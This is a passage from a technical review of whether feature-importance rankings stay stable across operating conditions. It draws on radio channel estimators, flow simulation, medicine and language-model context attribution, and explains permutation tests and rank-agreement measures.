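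The methods also differ in how the number of subcarriers they select changes with operating conditions. When selectivity rises, X-RACE selects many more subcarriers for the LSTM, while SHAP selects slightly fewer. When the modulation changes from QPSK to 64QAM, LIME selects more subcarriers for the three-layer network and the other methods select fewer. Engineers using different methods could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the effect of a regime.

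The bit error rates are only partial evidence about which method is right. X-RACE gave the lowest rate in the low-selectivity channel with QPSK, but unlike the other methods, it had also removed part of the LSTM's memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of inputs. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking such explanations by deleting inputs and by measuring how stable the explanations are across different channels and noise levels.

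### Changes within a frame

X-RACE assigns new noise weights at every symbol, so the ranking can change within a 50-symbol frame. Gizzini and Medjahdi used the low-selectivity channel to measure how long the weights take to settle, how far they move before settling, and how large the final gap is between data subcarriers and pilots.

At a low Doppler shift with QPSK, the weights for both pilots and data subcarriers settled at about 0.5 after five symbols. The pilots had no clear advantage, probably because the channel changed slowly and the receiver rarely misidentified a QPSK symbol. With 64QAM, the pilots' weight settled at about 0.19 after six symbols, while the data subcarriers tolerated more noise than before.

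At a high Doppler shift, the pilots' noise weights were lower, the gap was wider and the weights took longer to settle. Averaging over the whole frame would mix symbols from before and after the weights settle. This is the same problem as pooling data from two regimes, except that here one regime follows the other within 0.4 milliseconds.

### One model in six channel types

Ngorima, Helberg and Davel (2026), in *REACH*, instead examined a fixed model. They trained it with 16QAM on three types of vehicle channel, at ratios from 0 to 40 dB, then examined it on those three types and three new ones. The estimator processes a whole frame at once, as a grid of 52 subcarriers by 50 symbols. Each estimate in the grid is split into its real and imaginary parts, so the input has 5,200 numbers.

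REACH summarises the output as φ, the sum of the squares of all the output values. It scores an input by multiplying the input's size by the size of the gradient, which measures how quickly φ changes with that input. The score is a first-order estimate of how much φ would change if the input were set to zero.

A linear model with one output S = Σ w_kx_k shows what the estimate leaves out. Here φ = S², and setting xⱼ to zero lowers φ by

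2wⱼxⱼS − wⱼ²xⱼ²

Gradient times input gives only the first term. The second term is small if no single input contributes much to S, which is plausible with 5,200 inputs. In a nonlinear network the error can be larger, for example when the output has reached a limit and the gradient is therefore zero.

Ngorima and colleagues averaged the scores over 500 frames for each channel type and noise level. In every resulting map, the pilots scored highly throughout the frame, as did all subcarriers in the earliest symbols, which come soon after the known signal at the start of a frame. Between the pilots, scores rose with the distance to the nearest one, so the network relied most on data subcarriers where the pilots gave the least information.

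At 20 dB, the correlation between the attribution maps of any two channel types exceeded 0.81. The types formed two groups, with average correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 within the groups and 0.85 between them. Each group included both channel types seen in training and new ones. These correlations compare the sizes of the scores, so a few very high scores, such as those of the pilots, can keep the correlations high even if many lower-ranked inputs change rank.

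Data subcarriers accounted for between 65% and 92% of the total relevance, and their share rose with the signal-to-noise ratio in all six channel types. As the noise falls, the receiver estimates more symbols correctly, and the data subcarriers become almost as reliable as pilots.

To shift its reliance in this way, the network has to respond to the noise level, which it isn't given as an input. Such networks can contain information about the noise. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Network-Based Receiver Under Varying Signal-To-Noise Ratios* (2024), Tuononen, Korpi and Hautamäki trained a second network to predict the signal-to-noise ratio from the internal activity of a different neural receiver. The middle layers gave the most accurate predictions. This doesn't prove that the receiver used the information.

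A network can also process inputs differently even when its input maps are similar. In REACH, the relevance scores of the convolutional filters, which combine values from nearby subcarriers, had an average correlation of only 0.65 between the two groups of channels. The correlation was 0.995 after each block of layers added its result to the information passed on from earlier layers.

### Retraining on the selected inputs

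Ngorima and colleagues then selected the inputs that ranked in the top quarter for all six channel types at 0, 20 or 40 dB. This left 1,020 of the 5,200 inputs, made up of all 400 from pilots and 620 of the 4,800 from data subcarriers. They trained a smaller version of the estimator on these inputs, with the others set to zero, and compared it with versions trained on other selections of the same size.

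The table gives the difference in estimation error relative to the REACH selection, averaged over three training runs. Positive numbers mean a larger error, and 3 dB is about a factor of two.

| Selection | Pilot inputs | 5 dB | 20 dB | 35 dB | Bit errors at 20 dB, relative to REACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68–81 | +3.78 | +2.67 | +2.88 | 1.40 |
| All pilots, random data | 400 | +0.56 | +0.96 | +1.23 | 1.15 |
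| Largest input values | 87 | +9.09 | +8.45 | +8.20 | 6.17 |
| Largest gradients | 400 | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.86 | 1.00 |
| All 5,200 inputs | 400 | −0.80 | −3.07 | −6.06 | – |

Including all the pilots closed 85% of the gap between the random selection and REACH at 5 dB, but only 64% at 20 dB and 57% at 35 dB. Meanwhile, the advantage of using all 5,200 inputs grew from 0.80 to 6.06 dB. The unselected inputs all came from data subcarriers, so inputs from data subcarriers evidently became more useful as the noise fell. This agrees with the rise in their relevance share. The 57% figure is uncertain because results at 35 dB varied considerably between training runs.

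Selecting by gradient alone worked at least as well as selecting by gradient times input, while selecting by input size alone was worse than chance, so the useful information came from the gradient. At 35 dB, gradient selection produced 1.6 times as many bit errors as REACH, but this figure comes from a single training run.

Ngorima and colleagues chose the inputs using the new channel types and frames from the test set, so the test slightly favours REACH on those types. When they repeated the selection with training frames from the three original types, 865 of the 1,020 inputs remained, including every pilot. They didn't retrain the estimator on this second selection.

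Rankings of the network's internal filters were less useful. Ngorima and colleagues kept the convolutional output of 96 of the 256 filters in each block and trained the network further. Choosing the filters by relevance raised the error by 0.49 dB, compared with 0.37 dB for a random choice and 0.18 dB for keeping those with the largest weights. The share of filters with low relevance was still a reasonable guide to how many filters the network needed. A network with 210 filters per block, trained from scratch, had 32% fewer parameters and an average error only 0.16 dB higher.

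### Pilots at high signal-to-noise ratios

The results for pilots in XAI-CHEST and REACH seem to conflict. In XAI-CHEST, the pilots stood out more clearly as the signal-to-noise ratio rose, whereas in REACH their share of the relevance fell from as much as 35% to as little as 8%.

This is partly because data subcarriers outnumber pilots. If each of the four pilots scores 3 and each of the 48 data subcarriers scores 1, every pilot ranks above every data subcarrier, yet the data subcarriers hold 80% of the total score.

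In REACH, the pilots' share of the relevance fell although the numbers of pilots and data subcarriers stayed the same, so the pilots' advantage over data subcarriers shrank. An average pilot scores 6.5 times as much as an average data subcarrier when the data subcarriers hold 65% of the relevance, but almost the same when they hold 92%.

Both results can be true because the studies differ mainly in which ratio they changed. Gizzini and colleagues changed the training ratio, so each of their rankings describes a different network. When trained with little noise on a smooth channel, the network learned to work without most data subcarriers. Ngorima and colleagues changed the test ratio and kept the same network, which had been trained at all noise levels. It relied more on the data subcarriers when their estimates were good.

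XAI-CHEST also measures how much noise an input tolerates before the error rises, while REACH estimates how much the output would change without the input. For a fixed linear model, the noise mask would be the same at every test signal-to-noise ratio, but gradient times input could still change because it depends on the input values. The experiments also used different channels and modulations. An engineer could separate these explanations by training one network at 0 dB and another at 40 dB, testing both at each ratio, and computing both measures in all four cases.

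### Which inputs kept their rank

The pilots were the most stable inputs. XAI-CHEST gave all four the lowest noise weight at both levels of selectivity and with all three modulations when the training ratio was high and the amplifier added no distortion. X-REFINE also ranked them highest in every channel and modulation it covered, and REACH selected all 400 pilot inputs.

The pilots lost their clear lead when the data subcarriers were nearly as reliable, as at a low Doppler shift with QPSK or at a high test ratio in REACH. They also lost it when amplifier distortion or heavy noise during training made the pilots less reliable. Their lead thus seems to depend on how much more accurate their estimates are than those of the data subcarriers, a difference an engineer can measure directly in a simulation.

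The selection of data subcarriers varied much more. In XAI-CHEST, the best set included between none and 24 of them, depending on the channel and modulation. Because the network changed along with the conditions, these counts can't show how one receiver's reliance on its inputs would change when a car leaves an open road and drives beside a wall. REACH follows a single network, and the important data inputs had similar positions in all six channel types, although their total share changed with the noise.

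## Evidence from flow simulation, medicine and language models

Outside radio simulations, researchers can rarely change one condition and keep everything else the same. Two types of flow, for example, differ in their geometry, in the spread of every input and often in the model. Comparing rankings across such systems shows how much the order of the inputs changes in practice, but seldom shows why it changes.

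### Four types of flow

Engineers often simulate turbulent flow with equations for the average velocity and add a separate model for the effect of the eddies. Ji and colleagues start from the Spalart-Allmaras model, a standard one that treats the eddies as extra viscosity, and correct it differently for each type of flow. Their router selects the correction for a new flow. For each known type it has an autoencoder, a network that compresses the seven inputs at a point into four numbers and then reconstructs the seven from them. An autoencoder trained on channel flow reconstructs other channel flows well and unfamiliar flows badly, so its error shows whether a flow is of that type.

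Ji and colleagues computed permutation importance for this reconstruction task to check that the important inputs differ between flows. Each score is the change in reconstruction error, averaged over 20 shuffles and divided by the sum of all seven scores.

| Flow | Leading inputs | Physical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Wake behind an airfoil | Excess of rotation over strain, vorticity, pressure gradient | Layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up, away from any wall |
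| Channel | Extra viscosity, distance to the wall, angle between the velocity and its gradient | The walls shape the turbulence |
| Row of hills | Extra viscosity, excess of rotation over strain, pressure gradient, angle between the velocity and its gradient | The flow separates from each hill and circulates behind it |
| Square duct | The same three as in the channel | The walls shape the turbulence |

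The channel and the duct have the same leading inputs, although a real duct also has weak vortices in its corners. The inputs come from a Spalart-Allmaras simulation, which can't produce these vortices, so the ranking can't reflect them.

The router can classify flows as different even when they have the same leading inputs. Before it had an autoencoder for ducts, its best match recognised only 56.7% of the duct's points, far below the 90% threshold for classifying a flow as familiar. The router can also rate flows as similar when their leading inputs differ. In a flow over a curved step, the leading inputs were the excess of rotation and the pressure gradient, followed by vorticity and the angle. Three of these four also lead in the wake, but the router gave the wake a confidence of 0% and the hills 76.7%.

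A ranking based on reconstruction error may also be a poor guide to the physics. If a network copied its inputs perfectly, each input's score for squared error would be twice its variance, as in a linear model with weights of 1, so the ranking would only show which inputs vary most within the flow. Ji and colleagues chose networks with enough parameters that capacity wouldn't affect the comparison, which brings the networks closer to this case. Comparing the scores with the inputs' variances would show how much of the ranking those variances explain.

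The ranking also does not describe the corrections themselves. The correction for channels is a formula with one variable, the ratio of the extra viscosity to the fluid's own viscosity. Distance to the wall is a leading input for reconstructing channel flow, but it would score zero for this formula.

Each flow also appears to have its own reconstruction network, so the data and the model change together. The 20 shuffles show how much a score varies between shuffles, but not between training runs. Training one network on all four flows and examining it in each would separate the effect of the data from that of the model.

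### One milling model on different subsets

A fixed model makes the comparison simpler. *Efficient Milling Quality Prediction with Explainable Machine Learning* (Gross, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) used random forests to predict the roughness of milled aluminium, with data from 200 experiments. The inputs were machine settings, such as cutting speed and depth of cut, and force-sensor readings.

They first ranked the inputs by Gini importance, which adds up how much the splits on each input improve the trees during training and doesn't involve removing inputs. The ranking was the same for every roughness measure, with the main machine settings above the force readings. They then retrained without the force sensors. The average error fell from 3.6% to 3.1% for a measure of the surface's slope, but rose by about a quarter of a percentage point for two other measures. Unlike the ranking, the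 benefit of keeping the sensors therefore depends slightly on which measure is being predicted.

Gross and colleagues next kept the retrained slope model fixed and computed permutation importance on different subsets of the data. The rankings were largely consistent, but cutting speed and depth of cut swapped places between two subsets, which were apparently split by feed rate. Retraining can't explain the swap because the model was the same. The swap may be due to chance, since there were only 200 experiments and each subset contains few of them. They conclude that both inputs should stay in the model because each matters in some part of the data.

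### Survival over different time horizons

Survival models predict the time until an event, and the leading input can depend on the horizon, or how far ahead they predict. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2024) used data on 686 breast cancer patients, 299 of whom had a recurrence or died. The researchers trained a random survival forest and a Cox regression, which gives each input one weight for all horizons. They shuffled each of the eight inputs and recorded the rise in the Brier score at every horizon up to 2,600 days.

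| Horizon | Cox regression | Random survival forest |
|---|---|---|
| Before 500 days | All scores near zero | All scores near zero |
| 500 to about 2,000 days | Lymph nodes and progesterone receptors about equal | Number of affected lymph nodes first |
| After 2,000 days (Cox) or 2,200 days (forest) | Progesterone receptors first | Progesterone receptors first |

The models are the same in every row, so the late switch must come from the data, either from a real change in how the inputs relate to survival or from chance. Langbein and colleagues advise caution after 2,000 days because few patients and events remain.

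Langbein and colleagues also computed Shapley values for the forest's predicted survival curves, without using the patients' outcomes. On this measure, the number of affected lymph nodes ranked first at every horizon except between 500 and 600 days. The forest's late predictions therefore still responded most to this number, although correct progesterone readings did more to reduce the error.

An unchanged ranking can also hide a changed effect. In one of their simulations, a treatment protects patients at first and harms them later. Permutation importance ranked the treatment first at all times in both the Cox regression and the forest, but only the forest reproduced the reversal. The Cox regression can't, because it gives the treatment one weight for the whole period. A doctor who saw only the rankings would have no reason to prefer the forest or to suspect that the treatment becomes harmful.

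### Gene activity across cell lines and time

In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared two human cell lines two days into an experiment that used an RNA-cutting tool to reduce the activity of chosen genes. They examined one of the lines again after seven days. The models predicted how strongly each RNA transcript responded, using its abundance and its percentile rank within the sample.

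Shoeibi and colleagues ranked the two inputs by Shapley scores. They describe the agreement between rankings as high across cell lines and moderate over time, but give no numbers. This is weak evidence, because two rankings of two untied inputs can only have a rank correlation of 1 or −1. The inputs are also nearly duplicates, because percentile rank is calculated from abundance. Within a sample, both put the transcripts in the same order, so a decision tree can split on either with the same result.

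The correlation between the inputs and the target is more informative. On day 2 it was −0.28 in one cell line and −0.47 in the other, but on day 7 it was −0.001. A linear model trained on day 2 explained 33% of the variance in the other cell line, but did worse than predicting the average on day 7. Part of this contrast may arise because Shoeibi and colleagues defined the target as the day-7 response minus the day-2 response, which by itself tends to produce a negative correlation with abundance on day 2.

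They also recomputed the target from transcripts they didn't use for evaluation. The linear model then explained only 5% of the variance within its own cell line. In the other cell line, it did much worse than predicting the average, and on day 7 it did about as well as predicting the average. So even the finding that the relation holds across cell lines depends on how one defines the target.

### Removing passages from a prompt

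To score a passage in a language model's prompt, an analyst generates a response, deletes the passage, and measures how much less likely the model becomes to give the same response:

score = log p(response | all passages) − log p(response | all passages except one)

If deleting a passage lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the passage scores log 4, or about 1.4. Deletion needs no replacement value, but it moves the later passages closer to the start.

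*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses random combinations of sentences instead. It tests dozens of combinations, including each sentence with a probability of one half, and records the log-odds of the original response for each combination. It then fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present, and uses each sentence's weight as its score. The fitting method favours weights of zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 combinations were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences.

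The two methods can rank the same sentences differently. Suppose sentences A and B both contain the answer, and the log-odds of the response are 4 higher if at least one of them is present. Sentence C adds 1 to the log-odds regardless of the others.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one sentence | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over random combinations | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Sentences A and B are redundant, like the two identical thermometers. The random combinations reveal their influence because each is missing half the time. But they contain about half the sentences on average, so the scores apply to shorter prompts than the one the model answered. If the model's reliance on a sentence depends on prompt length, removing sentences changes the operating regime in which that reliance is measured.

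Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested their method with two language models on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and summaries of news articles. With 32 combinations, it did at least as well as deleting one sentence at a time. Scores based on attention, the weights with which a model combines information from earlier words, did nearly as well with one model but poorly with the other. The choice of model can therefore affect which attribution method works.

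They also had one of the models answer again using only the highest-scoring sentences, and its answers improved. Together, the discarded sentences had therefore made its earlier answers worse, even if few had much effect alone.

### Passages the model didn't need

Deletion scores are a poor test of whether a language model's statement came from a passage or from its training. *Cited but Unused* (2026) measured how well they separate the two cases using the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Across six models, deleting single passages gave AUCs from 0.54 to 0.67, and deleting all the passages gave 0.62 to 0.75. ContextCite scored 0.51 on one of the models. The suggested reason is that deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer at once, so it doesn't show which answer the passage favoured.

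This is consistent with the good results for ContextCite, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested how well the scores predict the effect of deleting sentences. A score can predict that effect accurately and still be a poor guide to where the statement came from.

Prompt length can also affect how an analyst interprets the scores. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) converts the positive deletion scores into shares of their total and counts a passage as used if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. A passage with a 20% share counts as used among ten passages but not among three. Since the average share is 1/k, at least one passage counts as used whenever any score is positive, even if every effect is tiny and the model answered from memory.

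Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, computed Shapley values for whole documents, using three language models, two search systems and three sets of questions. Relevant documents usually had high scores, and the others scored close to zero. The order of the low-scoring documents therefore means little, and a rank correlation that counts every position equally could be low even when the model still uses the same few documents.

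The order of the scores often differed from the search system's ranking of the documents. Depending on the setup, over 70% of the queries had mismatches among the top three documents. Analysts therefore can't use search rank instead of measuring reliance.

### Position and prompt length

*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) comes close to directly testing whether a sentence's position affects its influence. The researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time from 20 works of fiction and 20 TED talks and measured how much worse a model predicted a later passage. For 15 of the texts of each kind, they also separated a sentence's place in the text from its distance to the passage. Once they had accounted for distance, place made no difference in the talks. In fiction, the first one or two sentences had more influence, perhaps because they introduce the characters,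 but the extra influence was only about a tenth of the average effect of a sentence.

Answering questions from retrieved documents may work differently. *BERAG* (2026) tested two models on the same 256 questions about images, with the document containing the answer at different positions in a list of 20. The older model, Qwen2-VL, did poorly when the document was between 5th and 12th. The newer Qwen3-VL was more accurate overall but still did best when the document was among the first four. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), by contrast, relevant passages helped most at the end of the prompt. The experiments used different questions and systems, so the disagreement could have several causes.

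Both experiments moved passages instead of removing them, so they are only indirect evidence about rankings. If a model makes little use of a document in the middle of a list, deleting it from there should have little effect. The same document could then score high in one position and low in another for the same question.

The order of passages may also make deletion scores less accurate. *PICASO* (2025) tested whether deletion picks out the passage that answers a question, using a model that can process each passage separately and combine the results in a way that ignores their order. Deletion found the right passage more often when the model combined passages this way than when it read them one after another. The researchers attribute the improvement to removing the arbitrary effect of order.

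None of these results shows how the ranking of the same passages changes as a prompt gets longer. A direct test would keep the question, the model and a few passages the same, add irrelevant passages in steps, and delete each original passage in turn at every length. It would also have to vary the positions of the original passages, because adding new ones moves them.

One obstacle is computation, since a prompt with n parts needs n extra runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that far fewer can be enough if the model's output responds stably enough to deletions. To estimate all n scores with an error of about ε, its algorithm needs a number of runs proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, which doesn't depend on n. For an error of 0.01, this expression is about 215, which must be multiplied by a constant to get the actual number of runs. Scores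 much smaller than ε remain indistinguishable, so the method is better at finding the highest-scoring parts than at ordering the rest.

### Removing steps of reasoning

Models that reason in writing before they answer also produce some of their own inputs, because each sentence influences the ones after it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied which of these sentences determine the final answer. They used a model with 14 billion parameters and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, with 144 sentences on average, and scored the sentences in two ways:

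1. Forced answers: stop the model before and after a sentence, make it answer immediately 100 times at each point, and measure how much the distribution of answers changes.
2. Resampling: let the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from the point just before it. Compare the final answers, using only the cases in which the model replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning.

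Calculations had the largest effect with forced answers, but with resampling, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, for example by returning to an earlier step, mattered most. The model and the solutions were the same, so the change in removal method reversed the order.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Suppose one sentence proposes to check the leading digit and the next does the calculation. If the analyst forces an answer after the first sentence, the model may still answer 20, so this test attributes the correction to the calculation. If she removes the calculation and lets the model continue, it will probably redo the calculation because the plan is still there. Removing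 the plan is more likely to leave the answer at 20.

Resampling thus resembles retraining without an input, since the model can compensate for the missing input, while forced answers resemble adding inputs one at a time in a fixed order.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence and measured the effect on each later sentence. The results agreed only weakly with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention measures direct effects while resampling includes effects that pass through other sentences.

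The choice of problems is also an operating condition. If the model always solved a problem, resampling would give the same answer whichever sentence was removed, and every sentence would score close to zero. The ranking of sentence types therefore applies to problems of medium difficulty, and a comparison across difficulty levels would have to include problems where few individual sentences affect the answer.

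### Game-playing agents

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) applied perturbation to agents that play video games. They blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and mapped the changes in the agent's outputs. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the maps highlighted where a tunnel was opening, which suggested that the agent had learned to dig tunnels.

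Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) tested such interpretations in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* by changing the game. When they moved Breakout's wall sideways along with its tunnel, the highlighted area didn't reliably follow. In Amidar, where the player avoids enemies, an enemy's score had little to do with how close it was to the player. They concluded that the maps are useful for suggesting explanations but don't confirm them.

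Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020) later redefined the score in *Explain Your Move*, arguing that a change in the agent's outputs may have nothing to do with the move it chose. In their method, part of the screen or board scores high only if altering it specifically affects the chosen move and leaves the balance among the other moves mostly unchanged.

These experiments test whether a map explains an agent's behaviour, not whether a ranking holds across regimes. To test the second, an analyst could use one trained agent and compare the scores of the same objects, such as the ball, paddle and wall, early and late in the game. Fixed patches would be poor units for this comparison, as they are for photographs, because their contents change.

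## Testing whether two rankings differ by more than chance

Ranking a boiler's instruments on data from two different days may give two different orders, even if the load, the model and the removal method stay the same. A difference between the half-load and full-load rankings is therefore evidence that load affects the ranking only if it is larger than the differences between rankings made at the same load.

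Those changes can be large in small samples. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) ranked the inputs of a bicycle-rental model by their average SHAP values on 1,000 separate samples of 50 observations. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of the samples, and another, which placed the month and the working-day indicator differently, appeared in 29.1%.

### Variation that can pass for a regime effect

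| Source | Why the ranking changes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Finite samples | Each score is an average over a limited number of hours | Rank random halves of one regime's data |
| Random shuffles | Each shuffle gives the hours different replacement values | Shuffle the same data again |
| Training seeds | Random choices in training produce a different model | Train again with another seed |
| Near-ties | A small error in either score reverses the order | Compare the gap with its standard error |
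| Equally accurate models | One input can take over another's role | Compare several models with similar errors |

The other sources have a larger effect when scores are nearly tied. Suppose the true gap between two scores is Δ and the measured gap has normally distributed error with standard error s. A sample then gives the wrong order with probability q = Φ(−Δ/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and two independent samples disagree on the order with probability 2q(1 − q).

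| True gap, in standard errors | Two samples disagree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.3% |

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, separated some of these sources. They trained 50 boosted-tree models, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, on 30 measurements from 569 breast tumour samples. They called a pair of measurements unstable if more than 10% of the models reversed its usual order. When both the seed and the division into training and test data varied, 162 of the 435 pairs were unstable. When only the seed varied, 102 pairs were unstable. When only the seed varied and random subsampling in training was turned off, the seed had no effect and all 50 rankings were identical.

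The share of unstable pairs also depends on the attribution method. On the same tumour data, 91% of the pairs were unstable under permutation importance and 41% under SHAP. An analyst who uses permutation importance therefore has more reason to check whether differences are due to chance.

### Measures of agreement

Spearman's rho measures how far each input moves between two rankings. If there are d inputs without ties and input j moves by Dⱼ places,

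ρ = 1 − 6ΣDⱼ² / [d(d² − 1)]

Kendall's tau counts pairs of inputs. A pair is concordant if both rankings put it in the same order, and discordant otherwise:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Both measures are 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Top-k overlap is the share of inputs that two top-k lists have in common, in any order.

Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list. Let A_ℓ be the overlap of the first ℓ places. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use the version

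RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(ℓ−1) A_ℓ + p^d

with the sum running from ℓ = 1 to d and p = 1 − 1/d.

The orders 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 differ by two swaps of neighboring inputs. Four inputs move by one place, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Two of the ten pairs are discordant, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Both orders have the same top three inputs but a different first input. The overlaps A_ℓ at depths 1 to 5 are 0, 1, 1, 0.75 and 1, which gives an RBO of 0.77. The table compares the second order with two others that each contain only one of the swaps.

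| Order compared with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | ρ | τ | Top-3 overlap | RBO | Same first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.77 | No |
| 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | No |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.97 | Yes |

Swapping the top two inputs changes rho and tau by exactly as much as swapping the bottom two. An engineer who can buy only one spare instrument should therefore check directly whether both rankings put the same input first.

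Statistical software usually prints a p-value next to ρ, but this p-value tests whether the two rankings are unrelated. A small value shows that they have something in common, as expected for two loads of the same boiler, but not that they are the same. A ρ of 0.8 doesn't show that the rankings differ, because it can arise by chance. If inputs 1 and 2 are truly tied, and so are 4 and 5, two samples from a single regime will produce both swaps, and therefore a ρ of 0.8, one time in four.

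### Shuffling the regime labels

A more suitable test for a fixed model compares the observed difference with the differences that arise when the regime labels are random:

1. Run the model on every hour with all inputs in place, then with each input removed. Record how much each removal raises the loss in each hour.
2. Average these increases within each load, rank the instruments, and measure the distance between the two rankings, for instance as 1 − τ.
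3. Shuffle the labels "half load" and "full load" among the hours. Average the recorded increases by the new labels, rank again and measure the distance.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, say M = 999.
5. Count the n shuffles whose distance is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (n + 1)/(M + 1).

Only step 1 requires running the model, and the remaining steps only average stored numbers. For three instruments and 1,000 hours, step 1 takes 4,000 predictions with one replacement value per reading. All the loss increases for an hour must keep the same label, because they share that hour's prediction error.

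Suppose the thermometer and the pressure gauge swap places at full load while the flow meter stays last. One of the three pairs is then discordant, so the distance 1 − τ is 2/3. If 29 of the 999 shuffles give a distance of 2/3 or more, the p-value is (29 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.03.

The test works because, if the load made no difference, any hour's loss increases could equally well have come from the other load. The real labelling would then be one of many equally likely labellings. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) uses this argument to prove that, for independent rankings from two populations, shuffling the population labels limits false positives to the chosen rate.

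The 1 in the formula counts the real labelling. *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026) justifies this in its proof for random shuffles. The 1 also sets a lower limit on the p-value. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) used 200 shuffles to test whether a model had learned anything from brain scans, so its p-value could not fall below 1/201, or about 0.005.

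A p-value doesn't measure how large the difference is. To measure that, the engineer can split each load's hours into random halves and check whether rankings from different loads disagree more than rankings from the same load. Every comparison should use the same number of hours, since smaller samples give noisier rankings. If 1 − τ averages 0.30 between halves of the half-load data, 0.35 between halves of the full-load data and 0.36 across loads, changing the load adds little to the disagreement.

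### What the test assumes

Label shuffling tests whether the loss increases have the same distribution in both regimes, which is a stricter condition than having the same ranking. Suppose the thermometer's true score exceeds the gauge's by 1.5 at both loads. The difference between their hourly scores has a standard deviation of 5 at half load and 20 at full load, and the engineer has 800 half-load hours but only 200 full-load hours. Chance then reverses the order at full load in about 14% of such datasets. Shuffling the labels spreads the noisy full-load hours over both groups, so the smaller group shows a reversal only about 2% of the time. The test therefore reports ranking differences too often. Splitting the full-load data in half reveals the problem, because the two halves would disagree about a third of the time.

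The test also assumes that the samples are independent, but samples from a boiler in successive hours are usually similar. If the correlation between neighbouring hours is c and is multiplied by c with each further hour, the variance of an average is about (1 + c)/(1 − c) times what it would be for independent samples. For c = 0.8 this ratio is 9, so 1,000 hourly samples give about as precise an average as 111 independent ones.

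The remedy is to shuffle or resample whole blocks, such as uninterrupted runs at one load, so that the hours within each block stay together. This can leave very few ways to assign the load labels. With four equally long runs at each of two loads, there are 70. Swapping the two labels throughout gives the same distance, so the p-value can't fall below 2/70, or 0.029. With three runs at each load the minimum is 0.10, however many hours each run lasted. If the boiler changed load only once, no test can separate the effect of the load from everything else that changed over time.

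Sometimes the analyst already knows one way the regimes differ. For example, a bank may see more fraud in one period than in another. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) describes a version of the permutation test for classifiers that shuffles group labels separately among positive and negative cases. Applied to the bank's transactions, it would preserve each period's share of fraud, so a change in that share alone would not count as a difference.

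Finally, the model must be the same in both regimes, and the test should use hours it was not trained on. If it was trained on the half-load hours in the test, its errors there will be unusually small. If the models are adapted to each regime, the engineer can train several per regime, score each on held-out data from its own regime, and shuffle the regime labels of whole models. Five models per regime allow 252 labellings and a minimum p-value of 0.008. If a regime's five models all share the same training hours, the test accounts for variation between random seeds but not between training samples.

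### Intervals for ranks

The bootstrap is a common way to show uncertainty. The engineer draws 1,000 hours at random from her 1,000 hours, with repeats allowed, and ranks the instruments again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of an instrument's ranks looks like a confidence interval.

Neuhof and Benjamini found that rank intervals built from resamples fail to cover the true ranks. Suppose ten inputs are tied, so that any of them could rightly hold any rank from 1 to 10. The input that happens to lead in the original sample will also be near the top in most resamples, so its interval will stop well short of 10.

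Their alternative builds the intervals from pairwise comparisons. For each pair of inputs, it tests whether the average difference in their scores is larger than chance would produce. An input's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of inputs that score significantly higher, and its worst is d minus the number that score significantly lower. If the thermometer and gauge both score significantly higher than the flow meter but don't differ significantly from each other, each has the interval 1–2 and the flow meter has rank 3.

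Running many tests requires a correction because some will produce false positives. Neuhof and Benjamini offer Holm's procedure, which sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α divided by the number of tests, the next with α divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The radio receiver's 52 subcarriers require 2,652 one-sided tests, so at α = 0.05 the smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.00002. They also offer a bootstrap version.

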